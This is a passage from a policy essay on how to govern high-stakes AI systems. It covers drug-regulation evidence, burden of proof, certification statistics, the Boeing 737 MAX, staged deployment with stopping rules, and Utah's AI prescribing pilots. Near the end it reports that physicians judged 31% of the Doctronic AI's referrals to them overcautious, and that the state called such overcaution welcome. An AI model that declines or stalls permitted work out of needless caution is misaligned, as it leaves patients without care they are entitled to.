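Critics' best evidence against the last premise, that rules can screen out bad systems without unacceptable losses, comes from drug regulation. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, removed the 180-day limit on FDA review, and gave the agency control over clinical testing. Peltzman (1973) examined whether consumers had gained from the law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

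Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs each year from earlier prescription sales, earlier spending on doctors, and the number of drugs that companies had already introduced. It explained 80% of the variation. Peltzman then applied it to the years after 1962 and estimated that, without the law, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year, compared with the roughly 16 they actually introduced.

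A fall like that might be good news if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that quality had improved. Some states listed the drugs they would pay for on behalf of poor patients. Illinois listed 31% of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962 and 27% of those from 1964 to 1970. In California the share fell from 43% to 29%. Evaluations by the American Medical Association were more favorable to the law. On Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading, they cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. But the money patients had wasted on doubtful drugs was small compared with the value of the good ones that never arrived. Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases, and thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

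This result calls for caution because the method attributes to the law whatever else changed after 1962, including any shortage of promising research ideas and any caution that thalidomide itself caused. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly addresses this problem. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Relative to Britain, the American flow fell by 54%, while the equation puts it 66% below the predicted level for 1966–71. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the damage. Most of the new drugs in Britain came from firms that also sold heavily in the United States, so the American law probably held back new drugs in Britain too. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise concluded that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks in drug research,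 and found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms.

The 1973 article left out the law's specific effects on drug safety, which is a more serious limit for the present question. Peltzman reported that a separate analysis of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the loss larger, but the tax estimate does not include that analysis. Drugs from before 1962 had also already faced a safety review under the 1938 law, so Peltzman measured the cost of adding proof of effectiveness to an existing review. His estimate is little evidence of what it costs to require any review before sale, and no evidence of what it costs to make someone answerable or require reports.

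More recent work supports the general worry. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that when the United States made it easier for generic drugs to win approval from 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan also argues that studies of the FDA should count what people use while they wait for a drug to be approved, since they often turn to treatments outside the agency's control. Similarly, a patient who can't get an approved AI diagnostic tool may well ask a general chatbot about a lump instead.

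Still, Peltzman's 5 to 10% figure doesn't apply to software. A company can run a program on ten thousand old scans in an afternoon, whereas a drug trial needs patients and often years. The mechanism does apply, though, because requiring proof burdens good products as well as bad ones, and nobody sees the people a missing product would have helped.

Approval can also fail to screen out unsafe systems. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of companies capturing the agency that judges them. AI Now is sympathetic to strong regulation of AI, so its objection is harder to dismiss as an industry complaint.

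Requiring proof before deployment can also fail to protect people if the requirement is delayed, as has happened in Europe. Malgieri and Pasquale had called the draft AI Act too "timid". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and regards the reform that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 as mostly cosmetic. The reform mainly postponed duties, from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into products. Until the new dates, a provider can launch many such systems without the Act's assessment, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply. The delayed requirement protects nobody in the meantime, which is a reason not to make simpler duties wait for it.

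### Who bears the burden of proof?

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, would reverse Malgieri and Pasquale's presumption. In the book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that society can deal with most problems as they appear. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* applies this outlook to proposals like Tutt's, which it treats as part of an "onslaught" of regulation.

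Permissionless innovation is an attractive default where harm shows quickly and victims can get a remedy. It is much harder to defend without those conditions, because the compelling case that Thierer asks for may never appear. If a faulty score keeps a defendant in jail, for example, his detention produces no evidence that the score was wrong. Permissionless innovation therefore depends on much the same conditions as liability does in Shavell's account, and it is weakest for the same uses.

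The precautionary principle supports putting governance first. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger forms of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the risk, as Malgieri and Pasquale do for AI.

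The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong form of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because every option carries risks. Applied consistently, the principle forbids putting a robotaxi on the road, because it might kill someone, and also forbids keeping it off the road, because a human driver might kill someone it would have spared. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives an answer because they notice some dangers and overlook others, and the dangers of a new machine are easier to notice than those of a familiar practice.

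I think this objection defeats any argument that goes straight from grave harm to a ban.

This objection is weaker against a narrower claim about irreversible harm. Sunstein accepts a place for precaution against catastrophic or irreversible harm, partly because keeping options open can justify some sacrifice. Advocates of licensing can add that a delay is temporary, while someone wrongly jailed for a year can't get that year back. But a delay can also do irreversible harm if patients die during it.

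If there is good evidence that the system beats the baseline, waiting to deploy it means that some people lose their lives or liberty. Without that evidence, the harm of waiting is as speculative as the harm of going ahead, and the sensible course is usually to test the system inexpensively first, for example in shadow mode.

### Which version survives

The weak version holds up fairly well against all of these objections. It also corrects some of the faults that Shavell found in liability. If the law names who is answerable and requires reports of harm, victims are more likely to discover whom to sue, which raises q. Requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets raises the amount the injurer can pay. Shavell (2005) analyses such requirements, which already exist for drivers and for firms that handle hazardous waste. In the earlier numerical example, raising the amount a dangerous party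 can pay from $60,000 to $80,000, and its chance of being sued from 50% to 90%, cuts the chance of an accident from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 7,200. The regulator can achieve this without knowing anything about the product. The power to stop a system covers cases where money cannot remedy the harm, and it is most useful while few people depend on the system.

Peltzman's findings hardly apply to these duties, because a company can meet them without years of trials. Meeting them still costs money, and a nervous regulator may stop a system that was saving lives. Malgieri and Pasquale would probably object that an underfunded authority will not read the reports or dare to use its power. That can happen, but an authority too weak to act on a report of a death is unlikely to be good at judging a thousand pages of evidence from the same company. The licence fees that Malgieri and Pasquale propose could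 equally pay for inspectors.

The strong version of the argument does not hold as a general rule for high-stakes uses. Even where the potential harm is grave and lawsuits offer little protection, proof need not always come first, since a required precaution or a small monitored start may be a less burdensome way to control the risk. The case for requiring proof first is much stronger where harm is irreversible and nobody would notice it in time to stop it. The X-ray program that files away "normal" films unread fits this description, and a hospital can check it beforehand against films that radiologists have already read. The case for proof before use is similar for the bail score, but the records that could supply the proof don't include what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them.

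## What certification before use can and cannot show

A hospital or court that wants proof before using an AI system will usually ask for a certificate. Certificates differ in who examined the system, what they compared it with, and how much the buyer can conclude from a pass.

| | Who examines the system | Against what | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval by an authority** | A public body, mostly using the maker's evidence | A legal test, such as "safe and effective" for a stated use | The authority found the evidence for that use good enough |
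| **Type approval** | A public authority, often through a test laboratory | Technical rules for that type of product | A sample met the rules, and the maker must build every copy like it |
| **Independent assessment** | A body that the state recognises and the maker pays | A law's requirements or a published standard | The product, or the maker's way of working, conformed when the assessor looked |
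| **Self-certification** | The maker | Published standards | The maker takes responsibility for the claim that the product complies |
| **Safety case** | The maker writes it, and a regulator or outside reviewer may examine it | A safety goal for a stated use | The reviewer found the argument and evidence convincing |

A country's legal system determines whether it uses type approval or self-certification for road vehicles, according to the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). European countries use type approval, while the United States uses self-certification.

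The standard matters at least as much as the examiner. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that an automated car could meet every US federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards don't cover automated driving. An independent laboratory that tested the car against those standards would also pass it.

To write a safety case, the maker starts with a claim, such as that a car is no more dangerous than a careful human driver on certain streets, then breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Britain made the operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Because a safety case has no fixed list of tests, the method suits new technology that doesn't have good standards yet, but the people who write the case usually want to conclude that the product is safe.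 When a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, the official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe.

### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose a system harms someone with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of getting through n cases without any harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

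(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After n test cases without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if it were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases would be less than 5%.

To show that a harm happens in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, a tester needs about 300 cases in which it does not occur, and a hospital can often find that many in its archive. To show that a harm happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 30,000 cases without it, or about 47,000 cases if it occurs once during the test.

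Drug safety specialists use this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had liver failure, the trials show only that the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

The rule can also reject good systems. Suppose an authority requires 30,000 cases without harm to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000. A system with half that rate would pass only about 22% of the time, and a system with a tenth of it would still fail about a quarter of the time. Regulators can reduce these false rejections by running a larger test and allowing a few failures, but certification would then take longer for every system.

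*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

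| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is within 20% of an estimate equal to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

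A company can learn quite a lot about crashes before launch, but it can get almost no statistical evidence about deaths. It can't simply infer the risk of deaths from the crash rate, because a car that rarely has minor crashes may still have a rare fault that kills. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios, and that pilot studies may be essential before widespread use. Waymo's cars have since driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, but mostly while carrying passengers, so those miles don't count as testing before use.

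Phil Koopman, an American specialist in automated-vehicle safety, considers the RAND work dated. His mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) listed reasons why even a sufficient number of miles might not settle whether a vehicle is safe. Any software update or change on the roads may invalidate earlier experience, companies can choose a flattering human baseline, and a good average can hide risks that have moved from one group to another. Ladkin (2025), replying under the same title, did not consider the arithmetic dated and added that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years before RAND. The two positions are compatible. If Koopman is right about updates and baselines, a company needs more evidence than RAND calculated.

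### A scheme for certifying neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) says that no major AI law specifies a maximum failure rate for high-risk systems or a way to check that a system stays within it. The paper proposes a two-stage certificate.

In Stage One, a public authority sets δ, the highest probability of failure it will tolerate, and ε, the range of input variation the system must cope with, such as glare or dirt on a lens. It must publish both in advance. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, by which society accepts some deaths in return for mobility.

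In Stage Two, the developer tests the system against them:

1. It collects inputs that the system classifies correctly, such as street images in which it detects a pedestrian.
2. It makes many randomly altered copies of each input, all within ε.
3. It runs the copies through the system and records the highest confidence that the system assigns to any wrong answer.
4. It checks whether those scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do.
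5. It uses the curve to calculate how often an alteration would produce a wrong answer.
6. It averages the results over all the inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

Nobody has to see inside the neural network, so an outside body can repeat the test, including after an update.

The example in the paper is an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera. Levy and Perl take δ from aviation, where a catastrophic failure of a critical function may happen at most once in a billion (10^9) hours. They divide this among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, weighting each by how often the car encounters it:

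ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ,

where ω is the weight and P the probability of failure in that condition. If glare were present 5% of the time, for example, and the brake failed in glare with probability 10 in a billion, glare would use up half the budget. A developer whose system fails can look for the angles of glare that caused the trouble, retrain it and test again. The example is a worked design, and the paper gives no measurements from a real brake.

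The arithmetic causes trouble for such a strict limit. To calculate the margin in step 6, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from the truth. For a margin t and a permitted error probability α, it requires about

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

images. With t at one in a billion and α at 1%, that is about 2.3 × 10^18 images. A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but even a simple count with no failures would take 4.6 billion images. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is more realistic, since Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 2.3 million.

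The limit is also a probability per hour, while the test measures a probability per image, and the paper gives no way to convert one into the other. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each image had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong answer, a wrong answer would occur about once every 9,000 hours. A single wrong answer might not cause a crash, because the brake gets another image a thirtieth of a second later, but somebody has to work out how many in a row would.

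Step 5 assumes that the normal curve holds far beyond the data. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples can't show whether the curve still fits there. In one check on a language model, the method estimated a probability of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is close, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times a one-in-a-billion limit.

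The most serious weakness is probably in step 1. The test begins with images that the system already gets right, so it leaves out a pedestrian whom the system misses in clear daylight. The certificate would show that correct answers are stable, but not how often the system's answers are correct.

To show that an aircraft meets aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts, add backups, and closely control how programmers write and check the software. They don't prove it by sampling, which by the 3/n rule would take three billion flight hours without a failure.

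Stage One is much sounder, and an authority could combine it with simpler tests. The authority could require, for instance, that an X-ray program miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs. The developer would then have to find about 3,000 films that show a collapsed lung, and the program would have to detect every one. A hospital that sees one such film a day would need eight years to collect them, so several hospitals would have to pool their archives.

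### What no earlier test can cover

Even a perfect test describes a particular system in particular conditions with particular people, and all three can change.

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases resemble the later ones. Thirty thousand scans from one hospital are good evidence about its scanners and patients, but much weaker evidence about a clinic with older machines. The International Transport Forum gives the example of a company that tests its cars in a neighbourhood that is cheap to operate in but not typical of where they will drive. Makers may also tune a car to pass known scenarios, so the Forum wants authorities to keep updating and randomising them. Levy and Perl would add a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop when conditions fall outside ε. This would help as long as the monitor can detect conditions that nobody anticipated.

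A radiologist may look less carefully at films that a program has marked as normal, and pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop may step out in front of them more often. A trial with attentive experts won't measure either effect. These habits take time to form and depend on how well the system has worked, so a very reliable program may get the least careful supervision.

A software update can invalidate a certificate even for parts it doesn't change. The International Transport Forum explains that brakes that passed their test with one version of the hazard-detection software may behave differently with the next. A faulty update to a whole fleet also violates the 3/n rule's assumption that cases are independent. A company that updates its cars every month can't drive 275 million miles before each release.

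Broader testing can narrow all of these gaps. A developer can use scans from twenty hospitals, or watch ordinary radiologists use the program for several months. But the latest version of the program, its use in new towns and the habits radiologists develop later will always be at least partly untested.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation has some of the most demanding certification in the world, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification does not guarantee safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Its new MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

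Boeing had assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the various alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS. During development, Boeing had also raised the amount by which the software could move the tail surface each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials involved didn't know. Although this change came before certification, part of the assessment concerned a weaker system, much as if Boeing had updated the software afterwards.

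Levy and Perl praise DO-178, the aviation software standard, because no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under it. Their source dates from 2011, before the 737 MAX crashes, but the claim might still be technically true because MCAS, the flight control software involved in those crashes, did what its specification required. DO-178 mainly ensures that software meets its requirements, and the requirements for MCAS were wrong.

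The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, as critics of certification often point out. That is a fair criticism of this certificate, but it doesn't show that examination before use is futile. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. An examiner who knew about that test and was free to act on it could have stopped the design years before anyone died.

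The FAA's conduct between the two crashes is harder to excuse. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency could have grounded the 737 MAX, but left it in service while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on a reminder to pilots about the emergency procedure. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. By then most other countries had already done so. An authority may find it harder to stop the use of a product it has certified, because that means admitting its own finding was wrong.

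### Certificates that can widen, shrink or expire

One response is to certify a system for only a few uses and contexts at first. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose a certificate that lists permitted pairs of use and context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Testing has an early phase in the laboratory, a transitional phase in which testers put the system into situations where they expect it to fail, and a confirmatory phase of supervised real use. A system can move back to an earlier phase at any time.

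One example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot. Before anyone builds the drone, its designers can model the flight with two unknowns, the chance of losing the connection and the chance of regaining it. If they assume for simplicity that the two chances are equal, the model gives at least a 93% chance of a safe delivery. The designers might then permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection is below 15%. A suburb may meet that limit. If a city does not, they can improve the radio, add signal towers, or have the drone wait on rooftops until it can cross safely.

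This approach limits the permission to what the evidence supports. Testers also learn much more per mile by deliberately looking for failures than by ordinary driving. But showing that a harm is rare takes many trials, and this is true in every new context. A drone's record of 30,000 daytime deliveries without incident is little evidence that it can fly safely at night, so the count has to start again, or somebody has to argue that day and night flying are alike.

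Bakirtzis and colleagues cite the FDA's staged approval of drugs as proof that the idea can work. The comparison is imperfect, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never approved. Software could be easier to confine, because a maker can program a drone to stay within its permitted area.

For updates, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests testing only what changed and checking that the change has not broken anything else. This is sensible for conventional software, but with a retrained neural network it is often unclear what changed, because retraining can alter its outputs for inputs unrelated to the purpose of the update. The same problem applies to the FDA's pre-approved change plans for medical software.

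In the later paper *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) emphasise that regulators must also be able to restrict or revoke permissions when performance gets worse. They concede that the scheme assumes regulators can recognise good behaviour and enforce it. They warn that without better tools for measuring uncertainty, the scheme could become a checklist, hardly better than deploying a system and watching what happens. They leave open how much evidence should justify each new permission.

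*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying each deployment instead of the model. A certificate would cover a particular system in a particular place, including its data, human supervision and shutdown controls, and would expire on a set date. The deployment would be scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would have to reach the threshold on every score, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. An authority could suspend or revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved false, or the system changed beyond its approved scope. Insurers could refuse to cover anyone without a valid certificate.

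The expiry date is the most useful part of the proposal because it requires the company to show that the system should stay in use. Without one, a certificate remains valid until an official acts to revoke it, which the FAA failed to do in the winter of 2018.

The scores are less convincing, because Saparning reports no trial of the scheme and it is hard to see how two assessors would agree that a hospital's program scores 70 for alignment. The proposal also relies on digital fingerprints of documents to expose fraud. These can reveal changes made to an audit after it was signed, but they can't detect an audit that was already false when it was signed.

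The authority will also find it hard to decide how long a certificate should last. At 200 cases a day, a hospital needs 150 days to collect the 30,000 cases without harm that would rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000, and longer if it has to follow up each patient. A three-month certificate would expire before the hospital had enough new evidence to judge the program, while a five-year certificate would outlast many versions of the software. And if the hospital no longer has enough radiologists to work without the program, the authority will be under pressure to renew the certificate whatever the evidence shows.

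## How staged deployment works and when it fails

Certificates, even ones that expire, depend on evidence gathered before general use. Staged deployment starts while that evidence is still limited, so it protects people only if somebody measures the right thing and is prepared to stop the deployment.

### The parts of a staged deployment

Suppose a hospital wants to introduce the X-ray program that files away "normal" films without a radiologist reading them. The hospital might initially cap exposure at 50 films a day. It would need an outcome to measure, such as missed collapsed lungs, a way to find the misses, and a baseline, such as its radiologists' own miss rate. Before the first film, it would write down the condition for moving up to 200 films a day and a stopping rule. It would also need someone with the power and the motive to stop the program.

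Other things may change during a rollout, so the best baseline is a group of similar people who don't have the new system yet. If managers choose at random who gets the system next, those still waiting form such a group. When the Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination in the 1980s, it couldn't start everywhere at once, so it brought in the vaccine area by area in random order. Researchers could compare vaccinated children with those in areas that were still waiting. This method, called a stepped-wedge design, adds little cost when a rollout has to be gradual anyway.

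The people who can stop a deployment are often not the ones with a motive to stop it. The company can usually switch its system off fastest but loses money by doing so, while a patients' group may have strong reasons to stop the system but no authority to do it. Clinical trials deal with this through a data monitoring committee, a group of outside specialists who see the results while the trial is running and can recommend ending it.

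A gradual commercial rollout, such as the one Tesla plans for the Cybercab, has only the cap. One can distinguish it from a staged deployment by asking whether the company wrote down, before it started, what result would make it stop.

### From shadow mode to full use

A full sequence has five stages, although many deployments skip one or more.

| | Who is at risk from an error | What the stage can reveal | What it tends to miss |
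|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow mode** | Nobody | How often the output differs from what people decide | How people will react to the output |
| **A person approves every output** | People whose errors the approver overlooks | Which errors an attentive person catches | How the system performs alone |
| **Review afterwards** | Everyone in the stage, at least until the review | How the system performs alone, and any quick harm | Harm that appears after the review |
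| **Sampling** | Everyone, and nobody reviews most cases | Whether common errors are becoming more frequent | Rare errors |
| **Full use** | Everyone the system serves | Rare and slow harm, if somebody records it | Harm that nobody connects with the system |

Shadow mode is safe because no one acts on the program's recommendations, but this also limits what it can show. If the program would have given a patient a different drug, the records show only what happened on the drug the doctor chose. Similarly, court records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

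Human approval gives less protection if the reviewer gets used to agreeing with the program. A hospital can check for this by having the doctor decide before seeing the program's answer, or by including a few cases where that answer is known to be wrong. If the doctor approves the wrong answers too, the approvals are poor evidence that the program is safe.

The risk rises most when doctors switch from approving prescriptions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, because patients then start taking drugs that no doctor has approved for them. It would be prudent to keep the number of patients small during that switch and raise it later, so that the two changes don't happen at once.

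Reviewing a random sample of cases is a weaker way to catch errors than it sounds. Suppose a service treats 300 patients a month, makes a serious error with 1 in 100 of them, and has doctors review a random 10% of cases. It will make about three serious errors a month, but the doctors have only a 26% chance of seeing any of them in a given month.

### A rule for when to stop

A hospital that checks its results every week will eventually see a bad week by chance. If researchers run an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate at each of five evenly spaced points in a trial, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks.

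The American statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War, when the military wanted to inspect supplies without testing more items than necessary. The user chooses an acceptable error rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. After n cases with k errors, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = (p₁/p₀)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − k).

The likelihood ratio Λ is how many times more probable the results would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. Deployment halts if Λ rises to (1 − β)/α and advances to the next stage if Λ falls to β/(1 − α). The current stage continues while Λ is between these thresholds. α is roughly the chance of halting a system with the acceptable rate, and β is roughly the chance of passing one with the unacceptable rate.

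Suppose a 1% error rate is acceptable, a 5% rate is unacceptable, and α and β, the allowed chances of wrongly halting and wrongly moving up, are both 5%. Deployment then halts when the likelihood ratio Λ reaches 19 and moves up a stage when Λ falls to 1/19. Each error multiplies Λ by 5, and each patient without an error multiplies it by about 0.96. A single error never halts the deployment. A second error halts it if it comes by the 8th patient, a third by the 48th, or a fourth by the 88th. The deployment can move up after 72 patients with no errors, or after 112 with one.

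Testing for rarer errors takes far more cases. If an error rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 0.5% is not, the deployment can't move to the next stage until 734 patients have been treated without an error.

If results arrive in batches, a group-sequential design is more practical. The researchers decide in advance how many times they will analyze the results, and they require stronger evidence each time than they would for a single analysis. In the version the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, a trial with five analyses uses a significance threshold of about 1.6% for each, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

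For very severe harm, a regulator may prefer to stop deployment after one case. But a good system with many users is also likely to trigger this rule. If an unavoidable reaction affects 1 patient in 5,000, there is an 86% chance of at least one case among 10,000 patients. A one-case rule therefore makes most sense where stopping causes little disruption, for example because doctors are ready to take over.

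### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service on agreed terms. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults there. Patients pay $4.99 a month and upload a medical history and photos of their face. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments such as creams.

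Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review in the Utah pilot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily. In the last stage, a physician reviews a sample every week. Accounts differ on when the daily reviews end. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that they end after the first 500 prescriptions, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that they cover about 500 patients after the first 100.

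If the first 100 patients have no serious errors, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the bound is about 0.6%. This is good evidence against common problems but not rare ones. An error that seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. If the service later grew to 50,000 patients, the same error would harm about 50 of them.

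The bound of 0.6% is also slightly too low, because doctors approved the first 100 prescriptions before anyone used them. Those patients' outcomes reflect the combined performance of the AI and the doctors. If the second stage ends at the 500th patient, only 400 patients will have used the AI's prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, and the bound for them is about 0.75%.

A clean result also depends on what the reviewers can see. A doctor who sees only the same photos and answers as the AI may make the same mistake, for instance if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant. The company's figure of more than 96% agreement between clinicians and the AI's recommendations has this limitation. It also gives a harmless disagreement over which cream to use the same weight as a dangerous disagreement.

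The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter conditions than the press does. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. A pilot can apply to move on only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that automatically blocks a prescription, such as one for a minor or a patient with severe acne. Later, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month. A first stage of 100 patients seems unlikely to produce hundreds of cases, so the patient numbers in the press may be minimums.

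The same document requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then may not prescribe alone until further notice, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Having this fallback makes it practical to suspend the AI's autonomy after a single case. The state can also end the pilot at any time for any reason.

Governance is also largely in place. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record, and the company must carry insurance or be able to cover claims itself. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm. But Utah can't waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the tool is a medical device that needs FDA review.

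Prescribing acne creams is close to an ideal case for staged deployment, since most harm would be mild, visible and reversible, and patients choose to take part. The main thing missing is a comparison group of similar patients who don't use the service. Agreement with doctors may show that the AI prescribes as they would, but the state also wants to know whether the service improves access and health, and that requires the comparison.

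### Utah's earlier pilot for refills

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review every decision after the fact for the next 1,000, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. It requires the company to measure, among other things, agreement with physicians and how often pharmacists ask for a human, but sets no passing scores.

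The list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, so 250 patients would average about 1.3 per drug. A successful first stage could have shown that the system was generally competent while leaving most drugs almost untested. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

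The first five months of results, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, were as follows:

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% of all requests |
| The first physician agreed with the renewal | 91% of those recommendations |
| Either the first or a second physician agreed | 97% of those recommendations |
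| The AI sent the request to a physician instead | 28% of all requests |
| The physician considered this overly cautious | 31% of those requests |

The 97% figure probably overstates how well the system performs. A second physician reviewed cases where the first had wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and usually thought the renewal was fine. But no second physician seems to have reviewed the cases where the first agreed with the system, and one might have objected to some of those renewals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

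The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, gives a fairer comparison. It reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which suggests the AI is about as good as another physician at judging the information it collects. This comparison doesn't show whether a physician who examined the patient would have found something else.

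After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician still had to authorize every renewal, so this is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most of that measurement to later stages.

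Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well help patients, but at least part of the count should then start again, as with any update. The state's AI office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports.

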